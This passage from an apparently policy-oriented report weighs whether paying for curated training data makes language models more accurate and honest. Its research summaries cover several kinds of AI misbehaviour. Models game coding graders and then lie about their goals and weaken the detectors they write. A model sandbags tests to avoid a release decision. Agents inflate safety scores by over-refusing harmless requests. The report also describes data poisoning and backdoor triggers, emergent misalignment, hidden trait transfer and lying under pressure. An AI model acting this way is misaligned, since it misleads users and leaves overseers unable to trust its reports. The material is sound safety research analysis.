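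Public datasets also fall short on upkeep. The nonprofit EleutherAI released the Pile, a widely used collection of text, in 2020. It included copyrighted books and went offline after complaints, as *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) recounts. The nonprofit LAION withdrew its image dataset in 2023 after researchers found child sexual abuse material in it, and released a cleaned version the next year. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) contrasts LAION's dataset with Mozilla's Common Voice, to which volunteers knowingly contribute recordings of their speech. Contributors' consent prevents some of these problems, but someone still has to answer complaints, correct errors and keep the files available.

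Ai2 is still adding to the public supply of post-training data, the kind that goes out of date fastest. On December 1, 2026, it released DR Tulu 2, a small research agent trained entirely in simulated search environments, together with the data. Ai2's *Introducing DR Tulu 2* also describes a method for generating more of these environments automatically. But most of the tasks that leading developers commission from experts remain secret. Buying 100,000 such tasks at $200 each, the bottom of the usual price range, would cost $20 million, and many would become too easy as models improved. A public collection would therefore need a continuing budget to replace them.

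## Training experiments on factual reliability

Buying more expert tasks would make models more reliable only if a lack of good data causes their mistakes. Researchers can test this with ablations, which compare the errors of otherwise identical models trained on different data. The results depend heavily on which errors the researchers count.

### How often current models fail

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) tested 18 models on questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam. They wrote 136 sets of four closely related questions. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly on a single try. When a set counted only if the model answered all four questions correctly four times each, the same five averaged 85.8 percent.

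These figures overstate how often models fail in everyday use, because the team kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model, was right 97.8 percent of the time on a single try. If every attempt carried the same independent risk of error, it would get all 16 attempts at a question right only 0.978¹⁶ ≈ 70 percent of the time. It actually did so 92.4 percent of the time, so most of its errors must fall on a small number of questions.

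Few of the wrong answers seem to come from gaps in expert knowledge. About 73 percent came from misreading an image. In another 8 percent, the model accepted a false premise or answered the familiar version of an altered puzzle. Without any new data, longer reasoning raised Gemini 4 Carbon's score on the 16-answer test from 63.1 to 80.5 percent, though it helped little on questions about images. Buying a large amount of checked medical or legal text would probably barely change these scores.

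Models do much worse on obscure facts. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) gave four leading models from 2025 the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA, such as which years a particular Mexican politician was vice president. The models answered 28 to 47 percent of them incorrectly. Additional or better data seems more likely to help with such facts.

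### Filtering web text

Filtering before pretraining can discard nearly all of the raw text. One well-known dataset, for example, keeps only about 1 percent of Common Crawl. Two experiments from 2026 seem to give conflicting evidence on whether such filtering is a good idea.

In *TBDFiltering* (2026), researchers trained Gemma 3 models of several sizes from scratch on 172 billion tokens from three web datasets. They trained one version on a random selection and the other on pages that a language model had helped rate for quality. The version trained on filtered data scored significantly better on eight standard tests.

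Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, trained models with 15 million to 7 billion parameters and concluded that, with enough computing power, it is best not to filter the data. Their main comparison used 670 million tokens of Common Crawl and five filtered versions of it. Small models did better with filtered text, but models with at least 330 million parameters, if trained for long enough, did better with the unfiltered text than with any of the filtered versions.

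The team then added junk documents to the training data. Larger models performed little worse when these were strings of random letters, and they often improved when they were real web pages with the words in random order. A shuffled sentence about the capital of France still has "France" and "Paris" close together, so a model can learn something from it.

The two experiments differ in what was scarce. *TBDFiltering* fixed the amount of training and had plenty of text to choose from, so each good page replaced a worse one. Mohri and colleagues instead fixed the amount of text and kept adding computing power. Their strictest filter left only 2.1 percent of the tokens, about 14 million, so the model trained on them repeatedly.

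Mohri and colleagues predict that, at about 10³⁰ computing operations, training on a 240-trillion-token version of Common Crawl could work better without filtering. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so a model with a trillion parameters would have to be trained on the whole collection almost 700 times to use that much computation. Filtering should therefore remain worthwhile for some time.

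Neither result is much evidence about false answers. Mohri and colleagues mainly measured loss, which is lower when a model predicts unfamiliar text better, and a model can improve at that while still inventing facts. The experiments also don't isolate the effect of removing duplicates, because the strictest filter removed both duplicates and low-quality pages.

### Small amounts of false data

A model can easily tell random letters from ordinary writing. Mohri and colleagues accept that false text written in the style of good text could do more damage, though they didn't find large amounts of it in Common Crawl.

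In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) replaced a small part of the Pile, EleutherAI's text collection, with medical misinformation and trained models on the result. Replacing 0.001 percent of the tokens made the models more likely to repeat medical errors. The review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports a 4.8 percent increase in harmful answers. According to TechSpot, the damage spread to medical subjects that the planted text didn't cover, and later training on instructions did not repair it.

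The poisoned models scored as well as clean ones on the usual medical benchmarks, so a buyer who judged a dataset only by those scores would have missed the problem. Alber and colleagues caught 91.9 percent of the harmful content by checking the models' answers against a database of established medical relationships. By the review's figures, almost a fifth of what the check flagged was harmless. The database is itself a kind of curated data, although here it is used only to check answers and not for training.

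A second study suggests that a fixed number of bad documents can be enough to compromise a model, however large its training dataset. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues at institutions including the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They planted documents in the training data meant to make a model produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared in its input. The attack failed with 100 documents and worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. In a separate test, further training on clean data slowly weakened a similar effect.

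The 250 planted documents contained the attacker's phrase, which ordinary text rarely or never includes, so nothing contradicted them. A false claim about a common drug would appear alongside many true ones, so 250 is not an estimate of how many false pages would mislead a model about medicine.

Still, the result means that random checks are almost useless against planted text this rare, though they work well against a vendor that pads most of an order. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the planted text was 0.00016 percent of all tokens. If the other documents were about as long as the planted ones, that is one document in 620,000, and an inspector who read 10,000 at random would have less than a 2 percent chance of finding even one planted document. For bulk text, it makes more sense to control which sources get in and to test the finished model.

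Small expert datasets are different because people can read every item. In ClinAlign, for example, 250 documents would be about 3.6 percent of the collection, and several physicians read each question. Checking every item still matters in fine-tuning, because Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern when they planted examples at that stage. They also point out that outside contractors often supply fine-tuning data and that an attacker could become one.

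### Wrong labels in reinforcement learning

In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) found that a model trained on wrong answers did 8 to 10 percent worse on mathematics tests than one trained on correct answers. Some recent work had suggested that, with improved algorithms, models could learn almost as well from wrong answers, which would make paying experts to check them a waste of money. But the supposedly wrong answers in that work included correct ones. When Zhu and Kang rechecked the data and used only answers that really were wrong, the improved algorithms did no better than a basic one.

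Zhu and Kang also studied ordinary human mistakes in a task that turns questions into database queries. Training on the mistaken labels lowered accuracy by 5 to 12 percent compared with training on corrected labels. This is some of the most direct evidence that checking answers improves accuracy, because the experiment changed the labels and kept the tasks the same. But the study measured success at mathematics and coding, and a model that solves more problems could be just as confident when it fails.

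The mathematics result may also understate how much good labels matter. A model whose training answers were all wrong lost only about a tenth of its score, perhaps because it had learned most of its mathematics in pretraining. The loss might be larger in a field the model knows less about at the start.

### True facts that are new to the model

Correct data can also make a model less accurate. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) reports experiments on three models with about 7 billion parameters each, which wrote biographies, plot summaries and definitions of medical terms. The researchers trained some versions on text from Wikipedia and others on text the model had written itself, with doubtful claims removed. To find those claims, they either compared each claim with Wikipedia or used a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from a model's internal activity whether a claim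 is true.

The results for Mistral's biographies separate knowledge from caution. The table gives the number of claims in answers that were not refusals.

| Training text | Claims per answer | Claims that Wikipedia supports | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 63.1 | 29.6% | 1.2% |
| Wikipedia | 10.1 | 54.9% | 26.9% |
| Model's own text, checked against Wikipedia | 11.2 | 69.5% | 27.6% |
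| Model's own text, checked with the probe | 10.5 | 76.6% | 29.3% |

The original model made roughly 19 supported claims and 44 unsupported ones per answer, while the best version made about eight supported claims and two or three unsupported ones. Unsupported claims fell by more than 90 percent, but supported claims also fell by more than half, and the model refused to answer far more often. It became more reliable mainly by making fewer claims, partly because the researchers had shortened the training examples so that each method used the same number of claims.

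Training on Wikipedia text made two of the three models less reliable on plot summaries. The share of claims that the reference supported fell from 47.4 to 25.8 percent for Llama 2 and from 28.7 to 21.4 percent for Gemma. This is probably because many details were new to the models. Training on such details may teach a model to produce specifics whether or not it can recall them. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) summarizes a related result from Gekhman and colleagues (2024), who found that fine-tuning on new information first reduced false answers and then increased them.

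This makes a dataset harder to value, because a set of true medical facts could help a model that has already partly learned them and harm a smaller model that hasn't. But the probe needed little checked data. For the biographies, the researchers trained it with reference articles on only 250 people, while the model learned from text about 7,207. A funder might get more from a few hundred well-checked examples that help a developer find out which facts a model has learned than from thousands of new facts.

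### Why perfect data still leaves false answers

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* explains mathematically why a base model would state falsehoods even if its training data contained none. "Hallucination" is the usual term for a plausible falsehood from a language model. The argument starts with the easier task of judging whether a given statement is valid. Half the statements in this test are true ones from the training data, and the rest are random plausible errors.

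Any language model can take the test, because it assigns a probability to every statement. If E is the number of plausible errors, a statement counts as valid when the model gives it a probability above 1/E. Kalai and colleagues prove that

rate of false statements ≥ 2 × rate of mistakes on the test − V/E − δ

where V is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, is the difference between the model and the training data in the total probability they give to everything above that threshold. Pretraining pushes δ toward zero, since a model that gave those statements too much or too little probability could predict text better by adjusting it. For birthdays, V/E is small as well, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. A base model that can't tell true statements from false ones will therefore produce false ones.

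Models rarely make spelling mistakes because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays follow none, so a model that has never seen someone's birthday can only guess. Kalai and colleagues estimate how many such gaps there are with a method that goes back to Alan Turing. The share of examples that appear exactly once in a sample is a good estimate of the chance that the next example will be one the sample doesn't contain.

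In their example, 20 percent of birthday facts appear once in the training data, so a base model should get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong. The exact theorem is a little weaker. Suppose the data includes N = 100 million statements of birthdays, 20 million of them about people who appear only once. The theorem subtracts 2/364, or about half a percentage point, and a statistical margin of

(35 + 6 ln N) ÷ √N ≈ 0.015

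which leaves a minimum error rate of about 18 percent, minus δ. With only a million statements the margin would be nearly 12 points, and the guaranteed minimum would fall below 8 percent. The simple version of the rule is therefore best suited to very large datasets.

More data can fill some of these gaps. Models seldom get national capitals wrong because many documents mention them, and a funder could pay for similarly thorough coverage of common drug interactions. But adding text cannot supply a birthday that nobody has published, and it does not necessarily reduce the share of facts that appear only once. An archive of local obituaries, for example, would supply some missing birthdays but also add thousands of people who appear nowhere else.

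Cleaning the data won't remove these falsehoods, because the proof already assumes error-free data. It also holds when the training text contains many "I don't know" answers. But the theorem applies only to base models. Post-training can teach a model to answer "I don't know", so developers can prevent these falsehoods even when they can't supply the facts.

### Giving credit for "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues think developers use that option too little because most tests reward guessing. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined in 2025, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the other gave only partial credit. Without such credit, a model with a 30 percent chance of being right averages 0.3 points by guessing and zero by answering "I don't know."

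The proposed remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers and state the penalty in the question. A penalty of t/(1 − t) makes guessing worthwhile only when the model's confidence is above t. At a threshold of 75 percent, the penalty is 3 points, so a guess with a 30 percent chance of being right would score 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 points on average, and the model should decline to answer.

The 2026 experiment on SimpleQA shows how much current scoring can hide. Kalai and colleagues had each model answer every question twice, judge whether its two answers agreed, and give no answer if they didn't. The percentages below are calculated from the paper's rounded scores, so they could be off by about a percentage point.

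| Model | Right, before → after | Wrong, before → after | No answer, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 28 → 9 | 1 → 30 |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 44 → 14 | 7 → 44 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 47 → 15 | 4 → 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 30 → 20 | 33 → 46 |

For three of the four models, wrong answers fell by about two-thirds without any new training data. But right answers fell too, so every model would score lower on an ordinary accuracy test. When the questions stated the scoring rule, the same method raised all four models' scores at every penalty the team tried.

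Stating the rule alone did not eliminate overconfidence. With penalties of 3 or 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the extra check, so each would have done better by never answering. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that real users rarely say how serious a mistake would be. Even so, a funder that mainly wants fewer false answers could start by paying for better scoring, which might cost much less than new facts.

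### Mistakes in the answer key

Penalties for wrong answers make it more important that the answer key is right. If the key marks a correct answer wrong, the model loses one point under ordinary scoring but four with a 3-point penalty, because it gets −3 instead of 1. Developers relying on bad keys would then learn to make their models too cautious.

Even simple questions are hard to check. Kelly and colleagues had four people try the first question in each of 315 sets, and a reviewer attributed only four of the 248 wrong answers to a flaw in the question or answer key. The team kept the 251 sets whose first question at least three people had solved. A more thorough audit then eliminated 115 of those, or 46 percent, for problems such as ambiguity and incorrect answer keys. The audit also covered the related questions in each set and the automatic grader, so the two results aren't directly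 comparable, but they suggest that a quick expert review can miss many flaws.

Small errors in a test's answer key matter most when models are already good. If 3 percent of the answers are wrong, a perfect model will score about 97 percent, roughly what the best models now get on a single try in *Humanity's First Exam*. A developer whose model already scores that high couldn't reliably tell whether a new dataset had helped. Carefully checked tests would therefore be useful to every developer, including those that never buy the same training data, though developers would still need to keep the tests out of training.

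### Looking up the answer

A chatbot that can look up a drug's dose doesn't need to have memorized it. Retrieval is often a cheaper way to supply such facts, because an editor can correct a database entry without anyone retraining the model. Retrieval also avoids the risk that fine-tuning on an unfamiliar fact will encourage the model to make up others. Training still makes more sense for skills that can't be stored in a database, such as deciding which question to ask a patient next.

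Someone still has to check the sources that a model retrieves. TechSpot points out that even PubMed, a respected index of medical research, includes treatments that doctors no longer recommend. A model can also misread a correct page. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that accuracy will never reach 100 percent, even with search, because nobody can find the answers to some questions. A model still has to be able to respond "I don't know" to those.

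### From small models to frontier models

Most of the models in these training experiments had 13 billion parameters or fewer. The SimpleQA experiment used leading models but did not change their training data. Developers of the largest models run similar comparisons but seldom publish them. Results for the largest models could differ from those for small models, and in some cases the direction of the difference is fairly predictable.

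If the trend that Mohri and colleagues found continues, general filtering should matter less as computing power grows. Protection against planted falsehoods will probably remain important, since the number of documents an attacker needed stayed almost constant across a 20-fold range of model sizes. However, the models tested were all much smaller than the largest current ones, and the experiment tested gibberish rather than false beliefs. The two trends are reasons to spend less on tidying bulk text and more on checking where it came from.

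The problem with unfamiliar facts is harder to extrapolate to larger models. Larger models have learned more facts, so fewer will be new to them. But developers pay experts for material that their best models can't yet handle, so the data they buy may be unfamiliar however large the model is. A frontier developer could test this with an ablation that counts right answers, wrong answers and refusals separately, because a rise in accuracy alone could mean either that the model had learned more or just that it guessed more often.

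## Training experiments on honesty

More accurate training data can fix a chatbot that states the wrong dose because it learned the wrong dose, but not one that learned the right dose and still states a wrong one.

### Measuring honesty apart from accuracy

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, describe a test that distinguishes these cases. Each of its 1,500 examples concerns a checkable fact, such as the 2020 US poverty rate of 11.4 percent. The researchers ask the model about the fact three times in neutral terms and, for yes-or-no facts, add two indirect questions. If the answers agree, the researchers treat them as the model's belief, B. A separate "pressure prompt" gives the model a reason to say something else, perhaps by requesting a press statement for a client who would prefer a different figure. Another language model then extracts the claim, S, from the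 reply.

The model lies if its statement differs from its belief. Its honesty score is the share of examples on which it does not lie, while its accuracy depends on whether its belief is true.

Among ten leading models of the time, the share of examples with a lie ranged from 26.6 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63 percent for Grok 2. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60).

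The scoring may exaggerate the fall in honesty. MASK doesn't count a response as a lie when the model has no consistent belief, which happens more often with small models. Suppose a small model and a large one each lie about 40 percent of the facts on which they hold a belief. If the small model holds beliefs on half the examples and the large one on 90 percent, they lie on 20 and 36 percent of all examples, so the large model looks less honest although it lies just as readily. Evasive replies also don't count as lies, so a model could get a perfect score by always evading. Still, the results are good evidence that scale alone does not make models honest.

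*Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models*, a preview of one researcher's project, adds seven newer models. Most fit the old trend or fall below it, but two are far more honest than it predicts. Those two are also among the most accurate, so a capable model can be honest. The preview doesn't identify them, and neither scale nor accuracy explains why they differ from the rest. The obvious candidate is their developers' choices in post-training.

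### Fine-tuning on honest answers

In 2025, Anthropic compared ways of making models honest, using 32 test models that each showed some form of dishonesty. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a newsletter that summarizes research, reports that fine-tuning worked best. Training on examples of honest answers to prompts that encouraged deception raised the average rate of honest answers from 27 to 52 percent, and adding certain instructions to the prompt raised it further to 65 percent. The training data was unrelated to the test situations, so the gain carried over to new tasks.

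It is unclear what the starting figure measured. Cooney, Africa and Irving found in *Did you lie?* that models trained to lie often can't be shown to believe the opposite of what they say. If training has changed what a model represents as true, its false answer is an error rather than a lie, and "honesty" training that corrects the answer teaches the model a fact.

Marks, Nanda and their coauthors (2026) studied Chinese models with built-in political censorship instead of models artificially made to lie. Alibaba's Qwen3 models often state falsehoods about the Tiananmen protests but occasionally answer correctly, so they have the knowledge. Fine-tuning on general honesty examples made the models more truthful, but fine-tuning on Alpaca, an ordinary set of instructions and answers, also worked well. Perhaps almost any further training weakens the censorship. A buyer deciding whether honesty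 data is worth a premium should therefore compare it with the same amount of ordinary data.

Honesty training can also have a small effect when the model has an incentive to lie. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) put agents in business situations, such as dealing with a customer who was owed a refund for a charging station that came without its adapter. In situations the agents hadn't trained on, honesty training cut the rate of deception from 21 percent to 17 or 18 percent. Training that favored the business raised it to between 23 and 25 percent. In another version, the researchers selected training examples by whether the deception succeeded. The agents didn't clearly lie more often afterward, but in some tests more of their lies worked.

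### Training models to admit what they did

A model that misbehaves can still be honest about it when asked. In *Spilling the Beans* (2025), researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 examples of a model admitting a factual error in its previous answer. They then gave the model a secret objective, had it work on a task and questioned it. They scored how well its answers distinguished agents with a secret objective from those without one, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The original model scored 0 and the trained model scored 0.98. The trained model also revealed between 28 and 100 percent of the details of its objective, depending on the task.

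At the ClinAlign price of $2.16 each, 770 examples would cost about $1,660. The result transferred from trivia to complicated tasks, and in three of four tasks it held despite an attempt to mislead the questioner with a decoy objective. But the trained model still pursued its secret objective and was honest only when someone asked.

*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's version, in which the model follows every answer with a report on what the instructions required and whether it complied. A judge rewards this "confession" only for honesty, and the confession doesn't affect the reward for the answer. A model that cheated can therefore keep the reward for cheating and earn another for admitting it.

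The method relies on honesty being the easier way to earn the second reward. Suppose an honest attempt at a hard coding problem has a 10 percent chance of passing, while a trick has a 50 percent chance of fooling the grader. Reinforcement learning will favor the trick. A false confession might also fool its judge half the time, but the model can easily point to the trick it used. If the judge accepts that admission more than half the time, training will favor honest confessions.

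OpenAI tested this with a judge that was bad at counting. One request was for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model learned to write "(12)" after sentences of other lengths, and the judge became worse at catching its failures. The same judge also graded the model's confessions, yet their accuracy rose to nearly 100 percent.

In later tests on unfamiliar kinds of misbehavior, training made the model more likely to call what it had done a failure. The exception was sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. The trained model often admitted that it had submitted wrong answers, but not that it had done so to avoid a high score, which would have stopped its release.

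The confession judge doesn't need an answer key, so developers can use the tasks they already have and spend money on computing instead of expert labels. However, a confession comes after the answer, so a patient who has received false drug advice benefits only if someone reads the confession and acts on it.

### Text about AI in pretraining

Pretraining data also includes a lot of text about AI, including fiction and warnings about deceptive machines. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on varying amounts of such text to see whether it affected their behavior. Adding machine-written documents about badly behaved AI made the models behave noticeably worse, while adding documents about well-behaved AI cut their misalignment score, a measure of unwanted behavior in general, from 45 to 9 percent.

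The effect shrank during post-training but didn't disappear. The documents were synthetic, so a developer could produce more of them cheaply, and a public collection could include them. But the score doesn't measure honesty, and 6.9 billion parameters is small by current standards. Showing whether this text makes a model less willing to lie would require a test like MASK, run on larger models after full post-training.

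### Narrow training with broad effects

Small datasets can also make models worse. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples whose answers contained security flaws without mentioning them. The model then misbehaved on subjects unrelated to code, saying that AI should enslave humans, giving malicious advice and deceiving users about facts. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026), which reviews this research, puts the rate of such answers at about 20 percent, up from zero. It also cites a study in which making 1 percent of the training samples misaligned reduced honest behavior by more than 20 percent.

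At that concentration, a random sample of a few hundred items would probably include some of the bad data, but an inspector might not recognize it. Betley and colleagues also trained a model on the same flawed code but changed the prompts so that the user asked for insecure code for a security class. That model did not become broadly misaligned. A provenance check therefore has to preserve the request and its purpose along with the answer, because the same code can be harmless or harmful depending on the context.

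Other results differ on how far dishonesty spreads. In *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2026), researchers fine-tuned models to show narcissistic, psychopathic or manipulative traits. On a separate deception task, the models lied at about 48 percent of opportunities, up from 34 percent before fine-tuning. *Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are* reports that training mid-sized models on their own plausible but false reasoning had nearly the same later effects as training them on true reasoning. Even training on statements that contradicted the models' existing knowledge made them only slightly more dishonest elsewhere.

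These findings are compatible if models learn more from signs of bad intent than from false content. Betley and colleagues' classroom example supports that explanation, though the experiments used different models and tests. If the explanation is right, a wrong date in an encyclopedia article is a much greater risk to a model's accuracy than to its honesty, while a vendor's file of manipulative sales conversations could harm both.

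A flawed practice task can have a similar effect even if its text looks harmless. *AI Safety at the Frontier* describes an experiment in which Anthropic and the nonprofit Redwood Research let a model learn to cheat in real coding environments. Once the model cheated on more than 2 percent of tasks, it also began giving deceptive answers about its goals. When the researchers asked it to write programs to detect such cheating, the programs were only 65 percent as effective as normal. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable reduced the wider misbehavior by 75 to 90 percent, even though it still cheated almost every time. Better graders would protect honesty as well as accuracy, but adding a sentence of instructions costs much less and fixes part of the problem.

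### Traits hidden in generated data

In the same experiment, the researchers took the cheating model's outputs, removed the episodes of cheating that were the visible cause of its misalignment, and trained a new model on the rest. The new model was also misaligned.

Alex Cloud and colleagues had found a more extreme case in 2025. They made a teacher model favor owls and had it write sequences of numbers. After removing anything that wasn't a plain list of numbers, they trained a student, a copy of the original model, on the rest. When asked for its favorite animal, the student named the owl more than 60 percent of the time, up from 12 percent. Numbers from a misaligned teacher produced a misaligned student, even after the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

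The effect generally disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models. Cloud and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. If the teacher and student start with the same weights, a small training step toward the teacher's outputs also moves the student's weights in a direction similar to the teacher's, so it changes behavior that doesn't appear in those outputs.

Nobody can find a hidden trait by reading a list of numbers, though a careful reader with the full context could recognize the harmful code in Betley's data. The buyer therefore needs a record of which model generated the data, which base model that model was built on, and what training it had received. Such records matter most where many developers build on the same base, as they do with Alibaba's Qwen, because data generated by one derivative could pass a trait to many others.

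Labels can also be wrong in ways any reader would notice. After its 2025 comparison, Anthropic's team found that one file it had shared as honesty training data contained only dishonest answers. The researchers believe their own experiments used the correct data, but anyone who used the file without checking it would have trained a model to lie.

### Why ratings reward flattery

Preference data can teach dishonesty even if it contains no errors, because it records what people like. *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, notes that models trained on ratings learn to give untrue answers that people prefer. Raters enjoy reading agreeable answers and are convinced by confident ones they can't check.

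In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o a few days after its release because ChatGPT had begun to flatter users and endorse bad ideas. The company said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the signals that kept flattery in check. Users in a small trial before the release had seemed to like the new version, so the trial did not reveal the problem.

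Collecting more of the same ratings would make this worse. Suppose 60 percent of raters prefer a flattering wrong answer to a blunt correct one. With 11 raters, the majority favors the wrong answer about 75 percent of the time, and with 101 raters, about 98 percent. Adding raters does not correct a bias that most of them share. Extra physicians reduced errors in the ClinAlign example because each was usually right and their mistakes were independent.

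A better approach, consistency training, rewards a model for giving the same answer whether or not the user has stated a mistaken opinion. *AI Safety at the Frontier* reports that, in Google's tests, the share of answers that avoided the user's mistake rose from about 73 to 90 percent with no loss of accuracy. The training targets are the model's own answers, so no rater has to choose between them.

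Another approach is to penalize answers that a lie detector flags. *Avoiding AI Deception* finds that this can make a model honest if the detector catches most lies, the model trains on answers collected in advance, and training also strongly penalizes departures from the model's original behavior. Otherwise, the model may learn to evade the detector. Detectors are not yet reliable enough to rule this out. In research Anthropic published in August 2026, detectors trained on some kinds of lies and tested on a new kind barely beat a model that was simply asked to judge the statements.

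### AI agents that design the training

Researchers might not need to design these fixes themselves. Zhang, Sleight and Benton reported in *A3* (March 2026) that an AI agent had reduced sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and political bias in language models with little human help.

A larger study followed in August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Each team of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents had up to 48 hours to fix one of ten problems in a small open model. The agents read earlier research, proposed a training method and data, trained the model for about half an hour, saw its benchmark scores and tried again. They could not use test questions or copy answers from a stronger model.

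The deception experiments used the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model and three parts of the MASK benchmark. The best method closed 82 percent of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* gives an average of 85 percent over several runs, compared with 20 percent for methods from six human researchers. The comparison favors the automated researchers, because they picked the best of about 150 attempts, while the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score.

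The winning method succeeded mainly because of its data. It used ordinary fine-tuning on 2,000 to 2,600 examples, nearly all built from Gemma's own answers. The model answered a question in neutral conditions, then learned to give the same answer under pressure. Some examples came in pairs that differed only in whether a statement planted in the prompt was true. The model had to correct the false statement and accept the true one, so it couldn't succeed by contradicting everything.

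The improvement carried over to an unfamiliar deception benchmark and to a model 4.5 times as large. The improvement was much smaller in open-ended conversations, in which another Claude model invented new scenarios and rated the worst deception from 1 to 10. Gemma's average fell from 7.5 to about 5.7, only 28 percent of the way to the best possible score. Its score for following instructions dropped by roughly 10 points, although the test was too small to rule out chance.

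Data mattered much less for sycophancy. Chen and colleagues repeated the search on a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model while restricting what the agents could change.

| What the agents could use | Gap closed by the best method |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning, public data only | 6.0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, any permitted data | 4.5% |
| Fine-tuning with self-distillation, any permitted data | 18.7% |
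| Any permitted method and data | 26.4% |

Self-distillation trains the model to answer a question containing the user's mistaken opinion with the same word probabilities it would give without that opinion. Changing the training objective in this way quadrupled the gain, while more freedom to design data did not increase it. Each row is from a single run on one small model, so the difference between the first two rows may be noise. Across the ten problems, methods with more training examples generally scored no better, but this is weaker evidence because the methods also differed in other ways.

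A final experiment isolates the effect of data more cleanly because the agents could change only the data. Claude Sonnet 5 had to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, its best dataset closed 65 percent of the gap, while the released Opus 4.8 had closed 72 percent. The dataset contained about 2,400 examples from simple templates and public sources, whereas Tülu 3, an open model from Ai2, used roughly 300,000 preference pairs.

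The early Opus had already received some alignment training, so the result didn't come from the 2,400 examples alone. The agent also chose its best dataset using the same automated audit that produced the final score. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the gains in any of their experiments would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which commercial models normally go through.

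### Cheap data and scarce tests

A 48-hour search by five agents, at roughly $4 an hour each, costs about $960 plus the cost of training. A human researcher could earn $1,200 for one eight-hour proposal. If these methods also work on large models, there is little reason to subsidize a huge collection of honest answers. The deception recipe is more worth sharing than the answers because it generates new examples from whichever model is in training, which keeps the honesty labels from going out of date.

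The agents could work so cheaply because people had already paid for the tests they used as targets. Ren and colleagues first tried to generate MASK's pressure prompts automatically, but the results were repetitive and low-quality, so they hired people to write them. The writers had to pass a quiz, reviewers checked their early work, and independent auditors sampled 10 percent of the finished tasks.

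One good test is not enough to show that a method works. When Chen and colleagues had agents optimize a single benchmark for prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in a document, the best method closed 71 percent of the gap on that benchmark but 2 percent and −12 percent on two related ones. Agents also found that refusing more requests was an easy way to look safe. In a run on a 32-billion-parameter model, the highest-scoring attempt got 48 points but refused too many harmless requests, and the best acceptable attempt got less than 22.

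Automation may reduce the cost of testing too. The open-ended audits already use one AI model to invent situations and judge the replies, so nobody has to write each conversation. But someone still has to check the judge, and a Claude auditor may miss the same faults as the Claude agent it is judging. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that automated research could convince people that a dangerous model is safe even if no agent is trying to deceive them.

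Cheap curation therefore weakens the case for subsidizing honesty data and strengthens the case for subsidizing tests, which many developers can share. Those tests will need regular replacement, because an agent that can try hundreds of training methods in a few days will find a benchmark's weaknesses sooner than human researchers would. Even with cheap training data, developers have no benchmark to optimize for kinds of deception that nobody has noticed yet.

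## Ways to fund shared curation

A subsidy for curated data improves models only if it leads someone to produce data that would not otherwise exist, developers use that data, and their models become more honest or reliable as a result. India's count of more than 3,000 datasets on its public platform, for example, doesn't show that any of this happened.

### What a $100 million grant buys

Suppose a government spends $100 million on checked questions and answers, and developers would have bought $40 million worth of them anyway. The other $60 million pays for new data. Economists call this 60 percent share the grant's additionality. If developers use only half of the new data, they use $30 million worth, and each dollar's worth they use has cost taxpayers $3.33.

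The $40 million that replaces private spending can still save money overall. If only one developer would have bought that data, taxpayers just pay instead of the developer. But if four developers would each have paid $40 million for their own secret version, the public purchase saves them $160 million. After subtracting the $40 million of public money, the net saving is $120 million, which is more than the whole grant cost.

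The developers' owners get that saving, which is a reason to make developers contribute. The saving also depends on developers trusting the public version enough to stop buying their own.

Developers keep their data budgets secret, so a funder can't easily measure in advance how much curation its money would add beyond what developers would pay for anyway. The addition is probably small for coding tasks, which developers already buy in large numbers, and larger for small languages, shared tests and the upkeep of old datasets.

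### The designs compared

| Design | Who pays | Who chooses the data | Who may use it | How someone checks quality |
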